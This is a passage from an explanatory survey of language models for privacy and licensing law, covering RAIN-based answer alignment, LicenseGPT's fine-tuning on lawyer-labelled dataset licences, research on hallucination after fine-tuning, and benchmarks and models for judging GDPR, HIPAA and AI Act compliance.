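f = average of the scores × penalty

The average score is multiplied by a penalty, which is 1 if every score reaches its minimum and less than 1 if any falls short. In the second of three experiments, where the model scored its own text from 0 to 100, the researchers used the human answers to derive minimums of 90.74 for readability and 78.64 for correctness. They set the penalty for missing either to 0, so that high readability could not make up for low correctness. A draft with 98 for readability and 75 for correctness therefore scores 0 instead of its average of 86.5, while one with 92 and 80 keeps its average of 86.

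The method is only as good as its scores. The prompt for "correctness" was to look for factual errors in general, without reference to any particular document. A model that lacks information about Amazon's current policy can't reliably judge a claim about it that way. RAIN and MultiRAIN also don't correct a bad search, so if retrieval supplies the wrong passage, they help the model express the wrong information more clearly.

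The other two experiments varied the scores. In one, the model chose between opposites, such as honest or dishonest. In the other, the program calculated the scores itself, using the Flesch-Kincaid readability formula, which is based on word and sentence length, and BERT, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

### Twenty-one measures and no clear winner

Leschanowsky and colleagues evaluated the finished answers with 21 measures. GPT-4 scored the answers on five of these, including completeness and faithfulness to the documents. Another 12 were based on how similar an answer was to the policy excerpts or to one of two sets of expert answers. The last four covered features of the language, such as sentence length.

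For each measure, the evaluation counted the answers that were at least as good as the human ones. On most measures, an answer only had to match the lower-scoring of the two expert answers, which is a fairly generous standard.

On 18 of the 21 measures, most of the aligned systems beat retrieval alone. On each of the 21 measures, at least one did, but this is weaker evidence because one of eight systems would often come out ahead by luck. No MultiRAIN system beat RAIN on both preciseness and comprehensibility, so combining the goals has not yet produced the intended gain.

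None of the nine systems fully matched the human answers. Even when the program steered directly towards the same calculated score used in the evaluation, only some of the results reached the human standard on more than 60% of answers. The human answers had an advantage because they set the standard and so scored 100% automatically. On the similarity measures, a model could also fall short by giving a correct answer in different words.

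Mistral's scores for its own text were less helpful than the calculated scores. Steering towards text that Mistral rated as correct or readable did not reliably improve GPT-4's ratings, even when both models had the same definitions. A developer who relied on the model's own scores could easily overestimate how much the answers had improved.

The researchers also used principal component analysis to examine which measures rose and fell together. If five measures all capture preciseness, an answer that does well on one should usually do well on the others. Most of the measures did separate into preciseness and comprehensibility, but GPT-4's "correctness" rating followed neither group, probably because it covers general factual accuracy, while most of the other preciseness measures compare the answer with a text or a question. Some measures that work very differently gave similar results, and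 the researchers suggest that cheap calculations could sometimes replace expensive model judges.

This makes it hard to judge the legal quality of the systems' answers. A system can improve on 18 measures even if no lawyer has confirmed that it states the policy correctly. Leschanowsky and colleagues call their choice of measures for these legal requirements a "good-faith attempt", and ask how far a company may use an inaccurate system to give people legal information.

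### Cost, coverage and expiry

The expert method is slow. Seven people (two researchers, the technologist, three designers and the lawyer) contributed to 103 answers about one service. To cover the 35 apps in PrivacyQA with the same number of questions per app, a team would have to answer 1,470 questions, and it couldn't reuse many of the answers because each company's policy is different.

The automated method was also slow. The alignment systems took between 20 and 58 hours on one Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre chip, to produce 42 answers, or roughly half an hour to an hour and twenty minutes each. Users expect a reply within seconds. Li, Wei and colleagues had found that, with larger models, RAIN took only about four times as long as ordinary text generation, so better engineering might reduce the delay. The method may also no longer be necessary, since current models are much stronger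 than Mistral-7B and can usually write a short, clear answer without it.

Current models might be more useful doing the groundwork for the experts. *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* compares seven models at marking the parts of privacy policies that relate to the GDPR's transparency requirements. Splitting the task into smaller steps and adding targeted retrieval made the models considerably more accurate. If a model found the relevant passages, the lawyer would have more time to consider what an answer leaves out.

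Amazon's policy is also a limited source, however well a lawyer understands it, because it is the company's own description of its practices and the Fraunhofer team could not check whether Amazon follows it. Some questions also require knowledge from outside the policy. Ravichander, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incorporating Taxonomic Reasoning and Regulatory Knowledge into Automated Privacy Question Answering* that an assistant needs to know the relevant regulation and understand how categories of data relate, for example that a phone number counts as contact information.

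Answers about a service also become outdated when the service changes. One of the prompts in *Transparent NLP* included a sample answer telling users that they could choose to send Amazon text transcripts of their requests instead of voice recordings. The paper came out on 10 February 2025. In March, Amazon told customers that the option would end on 28 March (The Washington Times, 2025). The answer had probably been too broad from the start, because the option existed only on three Echo speakers, for users in the United States with English settings, according to the news agency UNB. UNB also reported that fewer than 0.03% of customers used it.

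The same change affected other answers. Users could still stop Amazon from saving their recordings, but The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reported that doing so would now switch off Alexa's personalisation features. An answer that explained only how to change the setting would still have been true, but it would have left out a warning users now needed.

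## LicenseGPT: fine-tuning on 500 licences labelled by lawyers

Lawyers can cover more material than the Fraunhofer team did if they only label it and briefly explain each label. In *LicenseGPT*, Tan, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on 500 dataset licences that four lawyers had labelled this way. The researchers, from Sun Yat-sen University and the technology company Huawei, wanted a model that could determine whether a company may use a public dataset commercially, for example to train a product.

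### May a company train a product on this data?

AI developers get much of their training data from public collections of text and images on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. A licence sets out what others may do with a collection. Some licences are easy to read, such as Creative Commons BY-NC 4.0, which lets people reuse the data if they credit the creator but prohibits commercial use. A company that wants to train a product on such data has to negotiate a separate licence.

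Other licences are harder to interpret. The licence for CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small labelled photographs, only requests a citation and does not mention commercial use. The licence for ImageNet, a much larger set, restricts commercial use, but some people argue that a company may still sell the output of a model trained on ImageNet because the company isn't selling the dataset.

*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes the same problem in building a corpus for a Dutch language model. The developers left out all data under non-commercial licences so that businesses could use the corpus too. They also assumed that a model might count as a derivative work, meaning an adapted version of its training data, because the law on this is unsettled. This matters because some licences prohibit adaptations, and reading a licence more carefully won't settle whether a model counts as one.

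### How the lawyers labelled the licences

Tan and colleagues collected 37,204 licences from ten platforms. They removed unreadable, expired and duplicate ones, which left 500: 146 general licences, 186 custom licences and 168 official terms of use.

The lawyers, who worked for the researchers' company, specialised in software and intellectual property and had between 8 and 20 years' experience. They labelled each licence as allowing commercial use, not allowing it, or unclear. If a licence allowed commercial use, they also listed its rights and obligations. Otherwise they gave their reasons. They labelled CIFAR-10's licence "unclear", explaining that permission for commercial use usually has to be explicit, and advised checking the full agreement or asking the dataset's creator.

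Each of the four lawyers first labelled the licences alone. They then met, discussed their labels and advice, and agreed on a final version. Tan and colleagues don't report how often the lawyers disagreed before the meeting, which makes the model's score harder to interpret. If lawyers working alone agree with each other on only 75% of licences, roughly the rate among the PrivacyQA experts, a model that matches their consensus on 70% is doing well.

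### Training on nine parts, testing on the tenth

The researchers tested eight existing legal models and chose the best, LawGPT, as their base model. It had already gone through continued pretraining on legal text. With seven billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a company's own computers, so the researchers didn't have to send their private labels to an outside provider.

They fine-tuned it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves the model's existing numbers alone and trains a small addition to them. For a table of numbers W inside the model, the new table is

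W′ = W + BA

where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the two together contain about 65,500, or 0.4% as many. This makes training cheap, and each run took about 20 minutes.

The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation to test the model on licences it had not seen. They divided the data into ten parts with a similar mix of labels, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. With all 500 licences, that means training on 450 and testing on 50 each time. For each test licence, the model received the full text and an instruction to act as a software lawyer.

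### What 64.30% means

The main measure is prediction agreement, the percentage of licences for which the model's verdict matches the lawyers':

prediction agreement = (correct predictions ÷ licences tested) × 100%

Three of the researchers compared the model's answers with the lawyers' by hand. They also used a program to calculate how similar the answers were in meaning.

| Model | Prediction agreement | Similarity to the lawyers' text |
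|---|---|---|
| LicenseGPT | 64.30% | 85.80% |
| Qwen-1.5 (general-purpose) | 59.72% | 83.10% |
| LawGPT (best existing legal model) | 43.75% | 50.25% |
| LLaMA-2 (general-purpose) | 40.28% | 92.00% |
| ChatGPT-4 (general-purpose) | 18.06% | 94.80% |

Out of 100 licences, LicenseGPT would label about 64 correctly, compared with about 44 for LawGPT and 33 for random guessing. Fine-tuning therefore adds roughly 20 correct labels, a large gain for 20 minutes of training. But about 36 would still be wrong, so a company couldn't rely on the results without a lawyer.

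Prediction agreement also counts all mistakes equally. A company that wrongly believes it may use a dataset could end up in court, whereas wrongly rejecting a dataset only means having to find other data. Tan and colleagues don't report these two kinds of error separately.

ChatGPT-4's text was the most similar to the lawyers', yet it got only 18% of the licences right, when random guessing should get about a third. This is partly because similarity is a poor measure of whether the verdict is right: "allows commercial use" and "does not allow commercial use" are nearly identical as text. But a score so far below chance also suggests that ChatGPT-4 was consistently applying a different standard from the lawyers, or that the prompt suited it badly.

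LicenseGPT's score depended on the prompt. Tan and colleagues tried 18 combinations of instructions, and the headline figure of 64.3% comes from the best one. Replacing only their own general instructions with a set written by ChatGPT-4 cut the score to 4.8%. The average over all 18 was about 44%, roughly LawGPT's score before fine-tuning. They report no such search for the other models, so the comparison probably favours LicenseGPT.

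The scores in the prompt experiment also match whole numbers of licences out of 42 (64.3% would be 27), which suggests the test set was small. On 42 licences, LicenseGPT's lead over Qwen-1.5 would be about two licences. The researchers report that the lead is statistically significant, but basing a purchasing decision on it would be risky.

### From 108 seconds to six

The four lawyers who had labelled the licences also tried the finished tool. The researchers split them into two groups and gave both the same ten new licences. The group without LicenseGPT averaged 108 seconds per licence, and the group with it averaged six seconds.

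Both groups have an accuracy of 100% in the published results. The researchers used the verdicts of the group without the tool as the correct answers, so that group could not score lower. The other group's 100% means only that it reached the same ten verdicts, and nobody compared the two groups' reasons for them.

LicenseGPT takes 2.4 seconds on average to produce an answer, so six seconds also leaves little time to read the answer, let alone the licence. If the tool is right 64.3% of the time, it has about a 1 in 80 chance of getting ten typical licences all right. Either these ten were easier than usual, or the lawyers spotted several mistakes within seconds.

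In interviews, two of the lawyers estimated that the tool would save them 40% to 50% of their time, far less than the 94% measured in the test. They were presumably thinking of real work, where they would check the answer. Another lawyer said that relying on AI alone to assess legal risk was "too risky" and that they would use it only as a supplement.

### What did the model learn?

Fine-tuning could have taught LawGPT new law, the format of the lawyers' answers, or how these lawyers read clauses that appear in many licences.

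The format of LicenseGPT's answers probably explains part of the gain. When asked about CC BY-NC 4.0, LawGPT replied vaguely that there were restrictions and that the user might have to credit the creator. LicenseGPT clearly answered no, explained the non-commercial clause and suggested negotiating a commercial licence. The large effect of the prompt also suggests that format matters, because rewording an instruction changes how a model answers without changing the information it learned in training.

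But a model should be able to learn three labels and a style of answer from a few dozen examples, and the improvement took many more. With 100 training licences the score was only 39.3%, lower than LawGPT scored before fine-tuning. It reached 52.8% with 250 and 64.3% with 450, although the last 50 licences added only 2.2 points. The model seems more likely to have gradually learned how the lawyers treat recurring clauses, for instance that a licence which only requests a citation is "unclear". Giving the model the lawyers' conventions as written instructions, without fine-tuning, and measuring how much of the gap closes would test this.

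New legal knowledge is the least likely explanation, because the prompt includes the licence text and the lawyers' notes mostly interpret that text. Research also suggests that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts.

### Fine-tuning with unfamiliar facts

The best-known experiments on this question are in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned one of Google's PaLM 2 models on simple factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first asked the base model each question 170 times, using different example prompts, and counted the fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data and tested the model on other questions, without letting it look anything up.

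The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it began to get other questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the facts are unknown, learning the known half adds 3.65 points, and learning the unknown half then takes away 4.15. The damage extended to facts that the base model had reliably got right. After brief training on unknown facts alone, the model answered 95.6% of those questions correctly. After 50 passes through the data, it answered 55.8%.

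Stopping early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". After long training, the resulting model was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. But it answered only 55.6% of all questions, so it gave slightly fewer correct answers overall.

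These findings come from one model, which is now old. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and found the same pattern. The models' accuracy on facts they had already learned fell by about 15 points as they learned new ones, and stayed stable when the training data contained no new facts.

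They also found that self-distillation reduced the drop to about two points, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Self-distillation adds a second term to the training loss that penalises the model for moving away from the answers it gave earlier in training. LoRA helped much less, so LicenseGPT's training method would not have protected it.

Kaplan and colleagues trace the problem to interference between similar names. Teaching a model that an invented town called "Bergadena" is in Greece can make it misplace real cities such as Milan. Accuracy fell by 39 points after training on a million invented towns with realistic names, but by at most four when the names were random codes. The same interference might occur in law, because legal texts are full of near-identical names. Learning the UK's Article 8A might make a model worse at the EU's Article 6(4), for example, though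 nobody seems to have tested this.

The effect is smaller when training data mixes facts with other material, as real training data does. When Kaplan and colleagues used a standard set of general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's score by only 2.6 points. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied the share of claims in a set of conversational answers that the model already knew. They then had the trained models write biographies of 500 people. Evidence supported 51.8% of the statements from the model trained only on known claims, compared with 39.5% for the model trained on half unknown claims. However, the first model refused to write 214 of the biographies, while the second refused 13. A legal assistant trained only on known claims would make fewer false statements but leave more people without an answer.

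These experiments apply only loosely to LicenseGPT, which is given the licence text and doesn't need to recall it. They are more relevant to attempts to teach a model the GDPR with a few hundred question-and-answer pairs. Becker and colleagues consider retrieval or continued pretraining better suited to adding knowledge, and Thomson Reuters used continued pretraining on its editorial content.

### When the licence is not the whole story

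A small expert-labelled set works best for a narrow question that comes up often, has a few possible answers, and depends mainly on a text the model is given. Researchers have tried something similar with GDPR fines to judge whether a use of personal data is lawful. The resulting model can also run in-house, which is attractive for a company with confidential documents.

But the label covers only the licence. Datasets often combine material from other datasets, and whoever assembled the collection may not have had the right to offer it on those terms. *Do Not Trust Licenses You See* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent, built at LG AI Research, that traces where a dataset's contents came from. Of 2,852 datasets whose own licences allowed commercial use, 605 (21%) were still commercially usable after this check. A perfect version of LicenseGPT would have approved all 2,852.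 LG's figures depend on its agent being right. Lawyers also check the findings, but the company does not guarantee their accuracy (LG AI Research, *About NEXUS*).

The licence shown may also be wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of popular datasets, found that 66% of the licences it analysed on Hugging Face were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the version on the site was often more permissive. Restrictions are also easily lost when developers train a model on a dataset and build an application on the model. According to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), permissive licences carry through both steps 95.1% of the time, but every category of licence with significant obligations does so less than 7% of the time.

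Sohn (2025) reports that a full review of one dataset, including its sources, takes a person over 2,400 seconds (40 minutes). Saving 102 seconds on reading one licence would shorten that review by about 4%. LG's agent does the whole review in about 53 seconds.

### Have general-purpose models overtaken it?

A newer general-purpose model could probably match LicenseGPT without special training. Qwen-1.5, which dates from early 2024, came within five points without any. It is much larger than LicenseGPT, with 110 billion parameters, but size matters little to a company that rents a model over the internet.

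The closest recent evidence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*. They gave general-purpose models the text of a licence, definitions of 23 terms such as "commercial use", and an example of the desired output. The models had to mark each term as something the user can, cannot or must do. If a model's answers conflicted, a second prompt told it to reread the licence. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max had F1 scores of 86% to 89%, while the best specialised tool scored 76% on ordinary software licences and 81% on licences written for AI models.

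The models might have memorised well-known licences, so Wang and colleagues also changed one term at a time, for example from "can" to "cannot". Scores fell by at most two points, which suggests that the models' answers were based on the text. Since the prompt included the definitions and example, this also supports the idea that much of LicenseGPT's gain from fine-tuning came from learning what the lawyers wanted.

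However, finding terms is easier than deciding what an ambiguous licence allows, and the correct answers came from a public website and the researchers rather than a panel of lawyers. F1 scores also can't be compared directly with prediction agreement. A proper comparison would score a current model against the lawyers' labels for the 500 licences, but Tan and colleagues kept the labelled dataset private.

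The lawyers' labels may now be more useful for testing models than for training them. Huawei could run each new general-purpose model on the 500 licences, see which ones it gets wrong, and add the lawyers' reasoning on similar clauses to the prompt.

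## Models that judge whether a use of personal data is lawful

Whether a company may use personal data depends on the law and on what the company does with the data, so a model that judges this has to apply the law to a description of events. Researchers have built several such models since 2024. Most classify an event as permitted by the law, prohibited by it, or not covered by it. Their vetted sources are statutes and decisions by courts and regulators.

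### LegiLM, an early attempt

In *LegiLM*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) started from Saul-7B, a small model with continued pretraining on English legal text. They trained it further on the GDPR, California's privacy act, official guidance, court decisions, privacy policies and a database of GDPR fines. They then fine-tuned it on data-sharing contracts they had written from templates and annotated with the GDPR articles each contract followed or broke. Each question in the fine-tuning data came with a yes-or-no answer and an explanation.

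A database of fines contains almost nothing but violations, so a model trained on it could learn to find a violation every time. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues had ChatGPT write lawful counterparts to the real cases. In one real case, a Spanish company extended a contract without the customer's consent. In ChatGPT's version, the company renews the consent automatically because the customer did not opt out, and the approved answer is that this complies with the GDPR. That answer is wrong because silence is not consent under Article 4(11), which requires a statement or a clear affirmative action. The researchers describe no legal review of these counterparts.

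LegiLM scored 68% on the researchers' test, compared with 62% for Saul-7B and 42% for GPT-4. Most of its lead over GPT-4 therefore came from Saul-7B rather than the new privacy material. The test is weak evidence because its questions and the training data came from the same collection of annotated material. In one published example, the answer to whether a contract is valid is "No", followed by an explanation of why it is valid. All three models are several generations old, and LegiLM is mainly of historical interest.

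### Five facts about a transfer

Later projects describe events using contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. Five facts describe the flow. Suppose a clinic sends a patient's records to an insurer:

| Slot | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic |
| Recipient | The patient's health insurer |
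| Data subject | The patient |
| Type of information | Diagnosis and treatment |
| Condition of transfer | The insurer uses the records to pay the clinic's bill |

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, generally allows this transfer without the patient's written authorisation, but generally not when the recipient is the patient's employer.

When the Berlin company starts using blood pressure readings for adverts, only the condition changes, which is another reason such reuse is easy to miss.

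Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, express the theory as a formula. A flow F complies if

for every (s, d, r, i) in F, there is a p in P such that p(s, d, r, i) is true

where s is the data subject, d the sender, r the recipient, i the type of information and P the set of conditions. In words, every transfer needs at least one condition that allows it. This is too generous for the GDPR, under which a company needs a legal basis and must also satisfy all the general principles, such as not keeping data longer than necessary. The formula does not directly limit the models, though, because they learn from verdicts.

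### PrivaCI-Bench and its 6,400 cases

Most of this research relies on the test that Li, Hu and colleagues assembled in *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025). The team came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), the National University of Singapore and Huawei.

| Law | Permitted | Prohibited | Not covered | Origin of the cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | 86 | 19 | 106 | Court cases |
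| GDPR | 675 | 2,462 | 0 | Real cases (prohibited); privacy policies and synthetic stories (permitted) |
| EU AI Act | 1,029 | 971 | 1,000 | Synthetic stories |
| Various US laws | 11 | 58 | 0 | Court cases listed by the ACLU, a civil liberties group |

The AI Act had only just come into force, so there were no court cases to collect. The researchers instead started from an online questionnaire that tells companies whether the Act applies to them, listed 3,000 possible combinations of answers, and had GPT-4o write a story for each. They call the questionnaire official, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, runs it.

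GPT-4o also filled in the five slots for each case, with the condition split into purpose and consent. Three of the researchers checked 30 cases for each of the three named laws and agreed with at least 96% of the verdicts. The "permitted" verdicts for the GDPR are probably the weakest, because the researchers assumed, without confirmation from a court or regulator, that what large companies write in their privacy policies is lawful.

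Six models first answered directly, without being given any documents. The best scores were 92% on the GDPR (GPT-4o-mini), 89% on HIPAA (DeepSeek-R1), 78% on the AI Act (QwQ-32B) and 70% on the ACLU cases (GPT-4o-mini). The GDPR score looks less impressive given that always answering "prohibited" would score 78%.

In a separate set of multiple-choice questions on identifying the slots, the models averaged 81% on GDPR cases, and 66% when the wrong options closely resembled the right one. They often correctly identified who was sending what to whom but still misjudged whether the transfer was lawful.

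### When looking up the law made answers worse

Li and colleagues then gave three of the models access to the law. Each model first explained the event in legal terms from memory. A program searched the regulation for provisions that shared words with this explanation, and the model discarded the irrelevant ones. The model then reasoned step by step from the event and the remaining provisions to a verdict. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

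| Law | Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning with retrieved law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Mistral-7B | 45.8 | 60.7 | 65.0 |
| HIPAA | Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7 | 72.4 | 71.5 |
| HIPAA | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 85.5 | 88.3 |
| GDPR | Mistral-7B | 72.3 | 68.0 | 43.4 |
| GDPR | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0 | 88.8 | 82.4 |
| GDPR | Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3 | 90.3 | 76.6 |
| AI Act | Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 43.5 | 45.6 |
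| AI Act | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.9 | 65.3 | 55.8 |
| AI Act | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.3 | 59.4 | 53.5 |

On the GDPR, retrieval lowered the accuracy of all three models by 7 to 29 points compared with a direct answer. On the AI Act, it lowered the accuracy of two of the three. On HIPAA, accuracy was much higher with retrieval than with a direct answer, but much of that gain came from reasoning step by step, which the models could do without any documents. The retrieved text added at most four points over reasoning alone.

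When the researchers supplied the correct provisions and the filled-in slots, the models did better than with any of the three methods in the table, so the text of the law was not itself the problem. The search must often have found the wrong provisions, which also happens in commercial case-law tools. An event might describe Meta storing passwords without encryption, whereas the GDPR refers to controllers, processors and appropriate technical measures. The model's own explanation was supposed to connect the two wordings, but if it identified the wrong legal issue, the program searched for the wrong rule. Matching words probably works better for HIPAA, because its cases tend to involve patients, doctors and medical records, as the law itself does.

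Retrieval could also help less on the GDPR. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* found that models already recall the numbers of its articles almost perfectly. Retrieval adds little when a model has already learned the rule, and it can still cause errors if it returns the wrong passage.

Qwen's accuracy may also have fallen partly because retrieval led to more answers that were neither "permitted" nor "prohibited". In these cases, either the model chose "not covered", which was never correct, or the scoring program could not read the reply. Based on a comparison of two published measures, the share of such GDPR answers seems to have risen from about 2% to more than 8% with retrieval, while the remaining answers stayed about 90% correct. The researchers limited replies to 512 tokens, so some may have ended before the verdict. Llama's drop, in contrast, came mostly from wrong verdicts.

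### Rewarding the right verdict

Context Reasoner, by much of the same team, trains a model on the legal cases. Hu and colleagues began with OpenThinker-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that another group had fine-tuned on 114,000 worked solutions, mainly to maths problems. They used four fifths of the PrivaCI-Bench cases for training and the rest for testing.

In the first stage, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote an analysis of each training case. A program checked the analyses for relevance and the right verdict, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenThinker on the 5,080 that passed. The second stage was reinforcement learning with a simple reward:

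R = 1 if the verdict matches the recorded outcome, and 0 if it does not

Suppose the model currently judges an event correctly in 70% of its attempts. A correct attempt then scores 0.3 more than expected and an incorrect one 0.7 less. Training makes the tokens of the first more likely and those of the second less likely. The algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits the size of each step by maximising the average of

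min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where A is the difference from the expected reward, r is how many times as likely a token has become since the last round, and "clip" keeps r within the given limits. With ε at 0.2 and A at 0.3, a token that has become 1.5 times as likely counts as 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 instead of 0.45. The model therefore gains nothing by moving further in one step.

The reward does not depend on the reasoning, so an analysis that cites the wrong article but reaches the right verdict gets the same reward of 1 as a flawless one.

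| Model | GDPR | HIPAA | AI Act | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.1% | 76.7% | 47.2% | 70.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 87.3% | 81.4% | 70.5% | 79.7% |
| After fine-tuning on legal cases | 91.7% | 86.0% | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.2% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.7% | 87.7% | 81.2% | 86.5% |

The seven-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the 671-billion-parameter model used to train it. Hu and colleagues report a gain of 17.6 points over Qwen2.5-7B. About 9.1 of those points came from the earlier maths training, 7.7 from fine-tuning on legal cases and 0.9 from reinforcement learning. Judging by the size of the test sets, reinforcement learning increased the number of correct verdicts by three out of 628 for GDPR and by one out of about 43 for HIPAA. It had a larger effect without the fine-tuning stage, raising Qwen's accuracy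 on the AI Act by 20 points.

The legal training also improved the model in other areas. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose to 70.5% from OpenThinker's 68.4%, and its score on LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal reasoning tasks, rose to 72.5% from OpenThinker's 63.5%. OpenThinker's maths training had made it worse at some things, though. On questions about the five slots, Qwen got 72%, OpenThinker 61% and the finished model 75%, so most of the improvement over OpenThinker on those questions regained what the maths training had lost.

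Such training may not carry over from one privacy law to another. *Cross-Domain Data Selection and Augmentation for Automatic Compliance Detection* (2026) reports that a small legal model trained on GDPR compliance had an F1 score of 0.86 on the GDPR but only 0.55 on HIPAA.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DAIS*, independently tested the published Context Reasoner model and confirmed its large gain on AI Act cases, but it did worse than its base model on GDPR cases. It scored 78% on the AI Act and 82% on the GDPR, while the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 41% and 89%. Differences in test cases or scoring may explain some of the disagreement with the original result.

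The advantage is also smaller with newer models. The same training raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, from 85.9% to 87.8%, but its HIPAA score fell. A company choosing a model today would gain little from this kind of training, unless it needs a small model that runs on its own computers.

### ContextLens and the missing facts

Suppose a model is told only that someone accepted ChatGPT's terms and conditions. Most models would call the consent valid, but if the person is an 11-year-old in the EU, a parent or guardian must authorise it. A lawyer would ask for the person's age, whereas a model that has to choose one of three answers will typically make an assumption.

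*ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also largely from the HKUST group, therefore divides the decision into smaller questions. GPT-4o first sorted the GDPR's provisions into four levels: the law's scope, special conditions (such as those for children and health data), ordinary provisions and general principles. Three of the researchers checked the sorting, and a legal expert validated the list of special conditions. For each provision, the model under test answers "yes", "no" or "not sure". A program then combines the answers using fixed rules, under which a special condition overrides an ordinary provision. If nothing clearly permits the event, the result is "prohibited". The program also lists every "not sure" as a fact to check.

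One of ContextLens's rules is legally doubtful. It lets Article 9, on sensitive data, override Article 6, which lists the legal bases for processing, although the researchers acknowledge that some scholars think both must be satisfied. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a body processing health data under an Article 9 exception still needed a legal basis under Article 6. An error in a rule affects every case the rule applies to, so it may be more useful for lawyers to check the rules than individual answers.

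| Model | AI Act, direct | AI Act, ContextLens | GDPR, direct | GDPR, ContextLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5 | 74.8% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 83.1% |

The excellent AI Act results come from a partly circular test. For this law, ContextLens has the model fill in an online questionnaire, and a program derives the verdict from the answers. The PrivaCI-Bench team used the same questionnaire to generate the test stories and their correct verdicts, so the model only has to recover the answers that GPT-4o turned into a story. That skill is useful, but a good score doesn't show that the questionnaire reflects the Act correctly.

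On the GDPR, where most of the cases are real, ContextLens lowered the accuracy of seven of the eight models. Models trained to reason at length lost the most accuracy, because they were unsure about more provisions. In one case, with a recorded verdict of "permitted", Microsoft updated its privacy policy and told its users. Gemini found no consent and too little information about any contract, so the program defaulted to "prohibited". Li and colleagues concede that Gemini may be right. But excluding the cases where no provision clearly permitted or prohibited the event raised Gemini's accuracy only from 83% to 85%, so the default rule explains only a small part of the loss.

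The lists of missing facts may be more useful than the verdicts. The three models examined found gaps in at least 98% of the cases, averaging five to seven per GDPR case. Two graduate students with a legal background reviewed a sample and almost always agreed that the gaps were real. But the models often disagreed about which facts were missing (a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A company could therefore get different follow-up questions depending on the model it uses.

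### Does a legal search model help?

If retrieval fails because the search handles legal language poorly, one remedy is a search model trained on legal text. ContextLens tested Legal-BERT, a small model from 2020, in place of word matching. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 91.2% to 92.2% on the GDPR but fell from 74.3% to 69.7% on the AI Act. With GPT-4o, the differences were about one point or less. With o3-mini, accuracy fell to 69% on the GDPR and to 34% on the AI Act, where guessing among three answers would score about the same.

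The researchers suggest that the AI Act is too recent for a model trained on older law. Legal-BERT also learned by filling in missing words in legal documents, a different task from matching an event to the rule that governs it. o3-mini's score is so low that it might also reflect a technical fault.

Newer models seem less easily misled by poor search results. Retrieval by word matching lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by one point on the GDPR and raised it by three on the AI Act, a much milder effect than in the 2025 tests. GPT-5's scores reportedly rose by four and five points. However, two tables in the paper list the same pair of retrieval scores for different models, so GPT-5's figures are uncertain.

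### What a correct verdict can hide

Many of the GDPR cases are easier than real questions because someone summarised them after the decision. In one summary, a property company "collected personal data without a legal basis" and ignored a request to delete it. That wording already contains the legal conclusion, so the model only has to recognise that it describes a violation. The Berlin company would describe its app as using blood pressure readings to choose adverts, and the model would have to identify the problem itself.

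*PrivaCI-Bench* found that its synthetic AI Act stories often lacked a coherent narrative, and that models had more trouble identifying the slots in them. *Safety Compliance* (2025) uses only synthetic cases, generated from the GDPR and the AI Act, to train a model by reinforcement learning. A model trained this way can learn the generator's reading of the law, including its mistakes.

The three possible answers also leave out "permitted under certain conditions", which is the answer a company usually needs. For the Berlin app, a lawyer would say that the advertising is permitted if users explicitly agree and can refuse without losing access to the app. "Prohibited" would be too strict, and "permitted" would be dangerous because it omits those conditions.

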